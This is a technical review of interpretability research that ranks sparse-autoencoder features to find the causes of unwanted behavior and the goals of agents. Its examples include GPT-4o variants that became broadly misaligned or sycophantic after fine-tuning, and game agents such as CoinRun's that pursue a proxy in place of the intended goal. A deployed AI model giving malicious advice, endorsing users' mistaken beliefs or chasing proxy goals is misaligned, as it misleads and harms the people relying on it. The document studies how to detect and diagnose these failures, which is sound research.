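OpenAI researchers have used attribution to look for the causes of unwanted behavior. They described an earlier method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice in one area and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much their activations rose during this training, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the behavior. The most effective,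 which they named "toxic persona", ranked tenth by activation increase.

That method requires a second model without the behavior. It can also miss the most important features, because a large change in activation may have no effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025) instead rank features within a single model, using SAEs that typically have about two million features. They sample pairs of completions to the same prompt, a bad one $C$ and a good one $C'$, and calculate how much each feature favored the bad one.

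Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ the average over many prompts, and $L(C)$ the model's loss on a completion, which is lower for more probable completions. The attribution for one completion is the mean-ablation estimate, with the vector's projection onto the decoder direction $w_i$ in place of the encoder's activation:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -\big(\nabla L(C) \cdot w_i\big)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot w_i\big)$$

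They average this over the prompt's tokens, subtract the result for $C'$, and average again over pairs. Since both completions follow the same prompt, the $h_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}_t\Big[\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot w_i\big)\,\big(\nabla L(C') - \nabla L(C)\big)\cdot w_i\Big]$$

The target is thus the difference between two losses, which serves the same purpose as the difference between two action logits at a fork in a maze. A feature that makes both completions more probable by the same amount scores zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced, because the aim is to find what caused its behavior, not what could produce some other text.

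Their first case was a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained on inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of completions and took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. The tokens most closely aligned with the top features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". They used 148 pairs for the second case, a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

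To check the rankings, they steered the misaligned model away from each feature and a separate, well-behaved model toward it, and had GPT-5 grade new completions. They did the same for the top 100 features by difference in activation between the two models. For both models, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behavior, and the average change was larger. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many features unrelated to the problem.

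One feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Using it to steer the well-behaved model toward bad behavior increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the strongest effect of any feature on either list. In ordinary text, it was most active in long, emotional political arguments. Steering toward it produced aggressive and inflammatory writing, so they named it the "provocative" feature.

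They call this overlap surprising, since malicious advice and excessive agreement seem like different problems. One possible explanation is that the feature controls a dramatic style that makes both more likely. The feature would then help cause both behaviors without representing an aim behind either.

### Controls

As with correlations, a researcher should rank features on one set of data and measure their effects on another. Guo and colleagues did this by rotating the five parts of their data. *Decodability is Not Causality* ranked features on half of its statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features that were on both lists still changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features ranked highly only by the probe and 1.0% for random features.

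Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the typical range for steering with random features alongside their results, but this control tests only the choice of features within a dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the dictionary itself in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), comparing trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on editing a model's behavior, and the trained ones 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the SAE's features are the network's own, so the whole ranking would be worth running on a random dictionary too.

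The validation step should also differ from the selection step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected features with gradients on existing completions, then tested them by steering new completions. In CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues chose features by correlation and then intervened on them. Demircan and colleagues did the same with TD-error features in Llama.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features with a measure very close to the one they used to test steering. They computed a feature's output score by amplifying the feature and checking whether the model assigned more probability to the words associated with its direction. They then measured steering by counting the same words in generated text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the count from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought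 no significant improvement. The random control rules out set size as the cause of the increase, but the overlap between the two measures could still contribute to it.

Results on a separate benchmark, AxBench, are better evidence. Filtering raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's earlier results for SAEs. The benefit of filtering itself appears smaller when measured against their own unfiltered runs.

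A researcher can also change the input instead of the network. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active in reasoning text than in other text. Across 22 configurations, inserting a few tokens associated with these features into non-reasoning text activated 45% to 90% of the features. This test can disprove an interpretation even when steering works. For an agent, the researcher could place a buzzsaw beside a plain wall to see whether a supposed wall feature responds to the buzzsaw.

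### From steering to goals

Guo et al., and Dupre la Tour and Mossing, judge a ranking by how much intervening on its top features changes the output. Attribution estimates this change, so the test favors it by construction. The test is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a behavior. Using it as evidence that attribution is the best way to find a goal would be circular, because neither study had a network with a known goal feature to check the rankings against.

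A feature can also control behavior without representing something the agent pursues, as the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating 16 of the features from both lists changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features pushed the model toward answering "false" but did not make it honest.

Strong steering can also produce effects that never occur in normal operation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines published features that can change whether a language model declines to answer a question. The original steering added a vector about twice as long as the activation vector, far outside the features' natural range. When the study instead set the features to values they take on other natural inputs, little of the difference in behavior carried over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability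 Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes what steering finds as a control handle, and argues that treating it as a variable in the model's own computation requires more evidence.

Searching directly for the largest effect makes this problem worse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that an intervention trained to maximize its effect can change the output more than patching the whole activation vector. A researcher can use the same comparison to check a ranking. If patching one feature between two game states changes the agent's choice more than patching the entire layer, the result needs an explanation. Other features might push the opposite way, or the edit might activate a pathway the agent doesn't normally use.

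## Can a ranking separate a goal from a proxy that always appeared with it?

Ranking by effect on the value estimate selected a coin-detecting feature in an agent that turned out to ignore coins. In *Understanding RL Vision*, attribution was usually positive for coins on ordinary CoinRun levels, and one of the four resulting features detected them. Langosco, Koch and three collaborators later ran the same published network on levels with the coin in a random place. Unless the agent happened to run into the coin, it ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

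They then applied the published attribution tools to the changed levels, where the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. When they repeated the factorization on play from these levels, no feature seemed to detect coins independently of context. Several features had many coins among their strongest examples, but some of these also had buzzsaws or colored ground. They considered this somewhat inconclusive, since the network evidently responded to coins in some way. In one episode with a moved coin, the value estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than in response to the coin.

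The attribution on ordinary levels may still have been accurate. The coin could have raised the critic's estimate there while the actor pursued something else, and training does not determine how a critic divides credit between a coin and a wall that always appear together. But a researcher who had only the ordinary levels would have had no reason to choose the wall over the coin as the actor's goal.

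### Varying the coin and the stage of the level separately

Langosco and colleagues got a clearer result when they tested their own agent on 950 images. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's average value estimate at any stage of a level.

Varying both factors also shows how they combine. Let $V_{cw}$ be the average estimate, where $c$ is 1 if a coin is visible and $w$ is 1 at the end of the level. The interaction is the coin's effect at the end minus its effect elsewhere:

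$$I = (V_{11} - V_{01}) - (V_{10} - V_{00})$$

$I$ is −6 for the invented critic that needed only one of the two objects and +6 for the one that needed both. In the real agent, the coin's effect was close to zero at every stage. This is evidence against both kinds of critic and is consistent with a critic that uses the end of the level but not the coin. However, the test compared group averages, so it could miss a coin that raises the estimate in some scenes and lowers it in others.

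Gradient maps were less decisive. Langosco and colleagues calculated the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, so they compared only the sizes. They acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat, judging from the maps alone. They divided each map by its own largest value, so a strong color in one map can represent a smaller gradient than a weak color in another.

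The claim that the agent ignores coins also needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right will hit many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that randomly alternated between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

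Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline: how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so it may have had a weak tendency to go for coins. If so, a coin feature should have a small effect on actions, and it would be correct to rank it low by that effect.

### Was the coin feature missing, or just not selected?

Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he gave several reasons why the lack of a coin feature was weaker evidence than it seemed.

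First, the changed levels differed in more than the coin's position. Hilton and colleagues had trained the network on the original version of CoinRun, but the changed levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't show the agent's velocity in the corner of the image. The coin-detecting feature also responded strongly to that velocity display, so removing the display could have affected the feature even if every coin had stayed in place.

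The team also used the changed levels both to choose and to score the features. A coin direction could still have had some attribution on those levels, but too little for the factorization to keep it.

If the coin's attribution did fall, the cause could be lower activation or lower sensitivity, since attribution depends on both. Suppose a coin feature has an activation of 2 and an average sensitivity of 0.02 on ordinary levels, which gives an attribution of 0.04, and its attribution drops to 0.01 on changed levels. The activation could have fallen to 0.5, which would mean that the earlier layers respond less to a coin away from the wall. Or the sensitivity could have fallen to 0.005, which would mean that the network detects the coin as well as before but the critic gives it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

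This distinction matters when looking for a goal. An agent that detects a coin and runs past it has learned to recognize the rewarded object but doesn't pursue it. If an agent's feature responds only to a coin beside a wall, the agent may never have learned to recognize coins without a wall.

A feature's strongest examples can overstate how much it responds to a particular object. If a feature gives coins a small weight, they may still appear in most of the images that activate it most. Hilton noted that in the original analysis, every displayed example of one feature contained a buzzsaw, although the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The features with mixed examples on the changed levels could similarly have responded mostly to something other than coins.

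A better experiment would move the coin in the original version of the game, so that nothing else changes. The researcher would keep the features found on ordinary levels, including the coin feature, and record each one's activation and sensitivity separately on the changed levels. The next step would be to patch the coin feature's ordinary activation into a changed frame, at the coin's new position. If the value estimate rose as much as it does on ordinary levels, the later layers would still be using the feature, so the attribution must have been lost in the earlier layers. A much smaller rise would place the loss in the later layers. Repeating the patch and measuring a difference of action logits instead of the value estimate would test the actor.

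Hilton suggested the main parts of this, except the patching. The published weights include networks for both versions of the game, but nobody appears to have published the result.

The nearest later evidence comes from a different agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper policies on levels with moved coins to decide at each step whether a CoinRun agent should take its own action or an expert's. One helper saw the game image and used the expert's action on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the activations in the agent's penultimate layer and used the expert's action on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

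That would fit a weak activation, but the penultimate layer is close to the actor's output, and the network may have discarded information the actor doesn't use by that point. Earlier layers could still detect coins. The second helper may also have had little need for a coin signal, because calling the expert near ledges worked so well that the pair outperformed the expert playing alone. Training a probe to detect coins from each layer would be a more direct test.

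### Which observations to score

The same attribution method, applied to the same network, gave different results for the coin on different levels, so a researcher has to choose the observations as carefully as the score.

| Observations | What they offer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Normal activations, and no need to guess the proxy | Objects that always appear together get credit in proportions that training did not determine |
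| Changed levels | Separate scores for objects that used to appear together | The researcher must decide what to move, and features may respond differently in unfamiliar scenes |
| Matched pairs that differ in one object | The effect of that object with everything else held constant | Features unaffected by that object score zero, so an unsuspected proxy doesn't appear |

Pooling the first two kinds of observation can hide the difference. If 990 of 1,000 frames come from training levels, the average score mostly reflects those levels. It's better to rank the features separately on each set and look for those whose rank changes. In CoinRun, the wall feature should stay high in a ranking by value estimate, and the coin feature should fall.

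Even the dictionary depends on the observations. Suppose a coin and a wall each add one unit to an activation vector, in perpendicular directions. If an SAE represents them with two features, each has an activation of 1, and the total activity is 2. But if they always appear together, a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The activity penalty therefore favors one combined feature, and no ranking can then separate the coin from the wall. This is less likely in an early convolutional layer, where the two objects activate different positions, than in a later layer that summarizes the whole image. Training the SAE on changed levels as well encourages it to learn separate features.

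Matched pairs avoid many of these problems, but only if the researcher already suspects the right object. With ten suspected objects, the researcher could remove each one alone or test all 1,024 combinations of objects to keep or remove. Even testing every combination would miss a proxy such as "move right", which isn't an object. Finding that proxy requires a level in which the coin lies to the left.

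In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle is an easily overlooked proxy for the height of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured both heights over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%, so less than 1% of the variance in one is independent of the other. At that correlation, the variance of a fitted coefficient is about 125 times what it would be if the heights were uncorrelated, so separating the two would take about 125 times as much data.

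Importance maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. The paper suggests, based on this, that the agents aim to send the ball past the opponent. But an agent that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball could produce a similar map. Hiding that paddle would test whether the agent relies on it, but a researcher who assumed that the agent was watching the ball might never think to try this.

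Another option is to compare agents known to generalize differently. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere in the level. But small changes to training don't always work. In the maze game, the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

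A researcher could train one CoinRun agent with the coin always in its usual place and another with the coin moved at random in a few levels, then rank both agents' features on the same ordinary levels. Both agents would succeed on those levels, but only the second would pursue the coin. If the top features looked the same for both, the ranking couldn't identify the goal from those levels. The researcher wouldn't have to guess the proxy, but would need an agent that has learned the intended goal, which may be hard to get outside simple games.

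### Proxies differ between agents

The result for one agent may not apply to another with the same training reward, because how easily an agent can detect a cue also affects which goal it learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that usually sits on a dish. While the two are in the same place, the shortest path to one is also the shortest path to the other, so the reward can't favor either goal. The environment represents the dish redundantly, with $D = 6$ in the main experiments, to encourage the agent to learn a policy based on the dish.

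Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This looks like a preference for color over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why an agent trained to reach a yellow line would choose a yellow gem over a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half of the time, but gems only about 20% of the time, so they redesigned the objects to remove this difference. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow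 gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well.

When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This happened because an image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. One that relies on green can treat a green line as its goal, which a person could mistake for a preference for shape. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variance in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel wasn't the only influence.

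Neither "yellow" nor "line" would have been a good label for what these agents learned. A researcher who made matched pairs by changing only the color or only the shape could get a clear result and still misinterpret it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that an explanation of behavior may be true for one trained network and false after retraining with a different seed. A ranking is therefore worth repeating on several seeds, although the results don't always differ. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun failure was consistent across seeds, perhaps because moving right is much easier to learn than finding the coin, whereas the red and green channels are about equally useful.

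Earlier training can also change the proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one color and shape, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. They tested the resulting 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When both tasks involved red objects, the agent's preference for red grew during the second task, and it learned much less about the new shape.

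Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Let $\phi$ have a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature, and let $w$ contain the agent's value for each feature. In the simplest case, where the agent learns all features equally easily, training changes $w$ to:

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Learning stops when an object's total value reaches $1/\tau$. Suppose this limit is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross then starts at 0.5, so only 0.5 remains to be learned. Training on it raises red to 0.75 and cross to 0.25, and leaves diamond at 0.5. Without the first task, cross would have reached 0.5.

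In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and learning one can affect another. Its average prediction error was 0.151, much lower than the 0.204 of a version that used only the last task. A version that included every task but ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model, at 0.153, so which tasks an agent has trained on seems to matter more than their order. Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, the opposite of the preference in the earlier maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their evidence for the effect of training history comes from patterns across many agents.

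Researchers should therefore consider an agent's earlier training when choosing which observations to record. In the simple example, the agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, but it never sees a diamond during its second task. A diamond feature would probably be inactive throughout that task, so zero-ablation would give it a score of zero and its correlation with reward would be undefined. Including observations from the first task could allow the feature to appear in the ranking.

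## What if no single feature carries the goal?

All the rankings so far score features one at a time, so they work best when each thing the agent may pursue has its own feature. This is roughly true of the maze agent, with its cheese channels, but not of an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game.

In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. The Heist study used a network with five convolutional layers, like the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues, and trained it on an unlimited supply of levels until it almost always succeeded. In mazes without locks, where the agent could walk straight to the gem, it still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time.

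### The same channels for every target

To see how the network represents its target, the researcher had the agent walk once through a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations four times at every step, once each with a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem in the same place. The same channels responded to all four objects. The channels' average activations for the four objects rose and fell together along the path, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers examined, but at a different level for each object.

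Maps of individual channels suggest a reason. Activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they rise to nearly zero around an object when the agent collects it. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. The activation level may therefore reflect the amount of work left as much as the next target. The two are hard to separate in ordinary play, because a red key becomes the next target only once the blue and green keys are gone.

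The researcher then added a constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer, in a maze with one object in each of four arms. Adding 4.8 sent the agent to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key first 52% of the time. The positive shift makes the layer's activations resemble those later in the game, when the blue key is gone, which would explain the switch to green. The study gives no firm explanation for the switch to red. The useful constants differ between layers and are hard to predict. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time.

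Setting activations to zero in three of the four arms redirected the agent to the remaining arm every time, although the maze was unchanged. This worked whichever object was in the arm, so the signal seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. The researcher removed channels from the intervention one at a time and found a set of 13, out of the layer's 32, that was enough to keep the agent out of a chosen region every time. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

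One possible explanation is that each channel mixes several quantities, which an SAE should separate. The researcher trained five SAEs on each of two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The SAEs preserved almost all of the agent's performance, but their features showed the same pattern, responding to several objects at different levels. This fits the other results, though an SAE would probably not separate targets that differ only in level, because each feature is a direction, and one direction with a varying activation can represent all of them.

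The study also set single channels and single SAE features to various values at one location and recorded where the agent went. Different values of the same feature sent it to different objects. However, most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show what the later layers can respond to, not how the agent normally chooses. Clamping to zero is better evidence because zero is within the normal range.

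Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can also store information in the size of an activation vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorize and repeat up to nine symbols. In networks with 48 or 64 units, the researchers could not change a stored symbol by editing a separate set of directions for its position. Adding the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to position, worked 83% and 87% of the time. With 1,024 units, editing separate directions worked every time. The Heist network was also smaller than usual, and a larger one might have room for a feature per target.

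Level and direction can also encode information together. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) examines a recurrent network that repeats words. In this network, the signal for a speech sound both shrinks and rotates with the sound's position.

### What a shared feature does to each score

The Heist study didn't rank features by any of the scores in the earlier sections, but an invented feature shows what would probably happen. Suppose its activation $f$ is 1 when the agent is heading for the blue key, 2 for the green key and 3 for the red key, and that the three cases are equally common. The target is the logit of the move toward the green key minus the average of the other logits:

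$$m = 2 - 4(f-2)^2$$

| Heading for | Activation | Target | Zero-ablation | Gradient estimate of zero-ablation | Mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 1 | −2 | −12 | −8 | +4 |
| Green key | 2 | 2 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| Red key | 3 | −2 | −12 | +24 | +4 |

Zero-ablation gives the feature a large effect in all three cases, so it would rank high whichever key the researcher was interested in. But zero is not a normal activation for this feature, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score that an activation of 2 sends the agent to the green key. The gradient estimate is zero when the agent is heading for the green key and has the wrong sign when the agent is heading for the red one. Mean-ablation replaces the activation with 2, so it also gives zero on frames where the agent is heading for the green key.

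Patching between frames with different targets keeps more of the distinction. Moving the activation from a green-key frame into a blue-key frame raises $m$ by 4, and the reverse patch lowers it by 4. These effects cancel in a signed average, so the researcher still has to report the pairs separately.

Ranking by correlation with return would probably also put the shared Heist channels near the top, since their activations rise as the agent collects objects and gets closer to the gem. Ranking by effect on the value estimate would do the same if the critic uses these channels to estimate how much remains to be done. In both cases, the channels would mark progress toward any target.

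In a convolutional network, the location of the edit also matters. Zeroing the Heist channels in one arm of the maze makes the agent avoid that arm, but zeroing them everywhere removes the contrast between the arms, so it could have a small or unpredictable effect on which arm the agent chooses.

### Curves, sets and whole episodes

A better summary of a shared feature is a curve of the target against the feature's activation. The researcher sets the feature to several values within its normal range and runs the rest of the network for each one. In the invented example, the curve rises from −2 to 2 and falls back to −2, which shows which level is associated with the green key. With 20 levels, 300 shortlisted features and 1,000 observations, this takes 6 million forward passes, or ten minutes at 10,000 passes a second.

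Some methods record only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to test hypotheses about text, does this by default, on the grounds that activation strength is not yet well understood. This is a reasonable precaution for text, but the invented feature is always active, so recording when it is active would give no information about the target.

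If the effect depends on several features, the researcher can score them as a set, as in the test of the 13 Heist channels. Other sets may also work, because the result of removing channels one by one can depend on the order. Tan and colleagues grouped the SAE features of their sorting-game agent by concept and took the highest activation in each group at each decision. In one episode, the groups for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active when the agent put a triangle in bucket 2. After the game rejected that move, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3, and the "bucket 3" group was active instead. They caution that this grouping can hide redundancy, since one active feature gives the same result as ten.

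The set of active features can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", keeps the noun's SAE features active and adds new ones. Sufficiently wide SAEs did this on artificial data. In language models, the active features changed much more than the meaning did, and features for the noun switched off. An SAE with a fixed number of active features has to switch one off for each one it adds. A set of features chosen from a few similar game states may therefore fail in slightly different ones.

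Even a set of features that makes sense can leave most of the variance in the activation unexplained. On the task of naming a gift's recipient, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identifies 15 features that respond to particular names. Together they explain 30.7% of the variance in the activation vector, while the full SAE explains 99.7%. Only an intervention on the other features can show whether they matter for the task.

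Ablating sets of top-ranked features also gives noisy results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines two benchmarks that judge an SAE this way. When Chanin repeated one of them on the same SAE with different random seeds, ablating 50 features each time, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. With 500 features, scores on both benchmarks fell as the SAEs trained for longer. These benchmarks compare whole SAEs, but the results are a good reason to repeat any set ablation with several seeds and set sizes.

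The third alternative is to plot activations over an episode. The Heist study found its mechanism this way, because the average activations jumped whenever the agent collected an object. A ranking that pools frames from many episodes discards their order, so it would not show these jumps.

### How the dictionary divides a concept

Sometimes the network does have one direction for a concept, but the SAE divides it among several features. This can happen through feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate features for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Splitting lowers a concept's rank when the score is an average over all observations. If ablating a coin feature has a mean effect of 2, and a larger SAE splits it into four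 features that are each active in a quarter of the cases, each has a mean effect of 0.5.

Absorption is harder to notice. One feature in the same family of SAEs seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" had absorbed part of the general feature and was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it.

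The activity penalty can split an object across several features, just as it favors a single feature for a coin and a wall that always appear together. Suppose instead that coins appear only beside walls, but some walls have no coin. The SAE can then learn one feature for frames with both objects and another for frames with only a wall. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total activity is lower than with one feature for each object.

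This can reverse a ranking. For the invented critic with $V = 1 + 5w + c$, the wall matters five times as much as the coin. But on a frame with both, ablating the combined feature lowers the estimate by 6, while ablating the wall feature changes nothing because it is inactive. The combined feature is active only when there is a coin, so a researcher would probably label it "coin" and conclude that the critic's estimate depends mainly on coins.

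Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. An SAE with too few features can instead merge correlated ones, which the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging. For example, a feature that combines a coin and a wall would add the wall's representation to the activations even when the coin appears alone. Changing the dictionary's size therefore replaces one bias with another, and the reconstruction error can still contain information at any size. It makes sense to rank features from dictionaries of several sizes and check their labels on changed levels.

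### Different features from the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single dictionary probably omits some interpretable features.

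Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features. This figure is the average similarity of matched features, not the share above a threshold, so it doesn't directly contradict the lower figures. Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in tests on artificial data, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent in tests on language models.

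An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million vectors came close to the larger run's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million vectors, 29% matched.

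The features at the top of an ablation ranking are probably more reproducible than these averages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

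The individual directions of unstable features changed between runs, but together they spanned largely the same space, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This suggests the features are not just noise. If a goal lies in such a space, each run divides it among different features with small effects, and all of them may rank low. Ablating the whole space would detect the goal, but in GPT-2 the space had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, too large for the ablation to identify a specific goal.

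SAEs for small agents take little compute to train, so a researcher can train five, rank the features of each, and see which top features recur.

### Unstable links between features

A researcher who has found a candidate goal feature may want to know which earlier features activate it. An attribution graph estimates this by using gradients to predict how a change to each feature in one layer affects the features in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that these predictions are often poor for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores. If the cutoff is 5 and a feature's score rises from 4.99 to 5.01, its activation jumps from 0 to 5.01, but the gradient graph predicts no change because the feature was inactive.

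These jumps are common. In five pairs of public SAEs for small language models, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted, on average, for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs without a fixed number of active features, that share was 5%.

Li's correction adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the highest $k$ again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. However, when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the corrected graph predicted the output less accurately, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The reconstruction error also changes when features switch on or off, and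 this cancels much of the jump inside the model.

Many of the jumps therefore come more from the second dictionary than from the network. Scoring features directly against the value estimate or a logit difference avoids this problem, because the calculation doesn't pass through a second dictionary.

Graphs from different training runs show the same sensitivity to the cutoff. Li expressed one run's graph as combinations of another run's features. Using all of those features reproduced 85% of the graph, but using only the active ones reproduced 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. The two dictionaries contained much of the same information but often had different features just above the cutoff.

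### Goals that are not in the activations

A feature can represent a goal only if the goal is in the activations. The Heist agent's target changes during an episode, so the network has to keep track of it. A linear probe could read the current target from one layer with 99.3% accuracy. An agent that always pursues the same thing may not need to represent it, because its weights could turn each observation into a suitable action.

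The Craftax study looked for goals in the activations of a transformer agent with about 5 million weights. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher trained linear probes on the activations to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, so there was no sign that the activations contained extra information about goals. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

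Next, the researcher retrained copies of the agent with different rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. Transplanting the weights that changed most into the original agent made it earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. This took between about 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total). Training with the same reward on different random seeds changed many of the same weights. Transplanting the weights for two rewards together usually made the agent pursue both.

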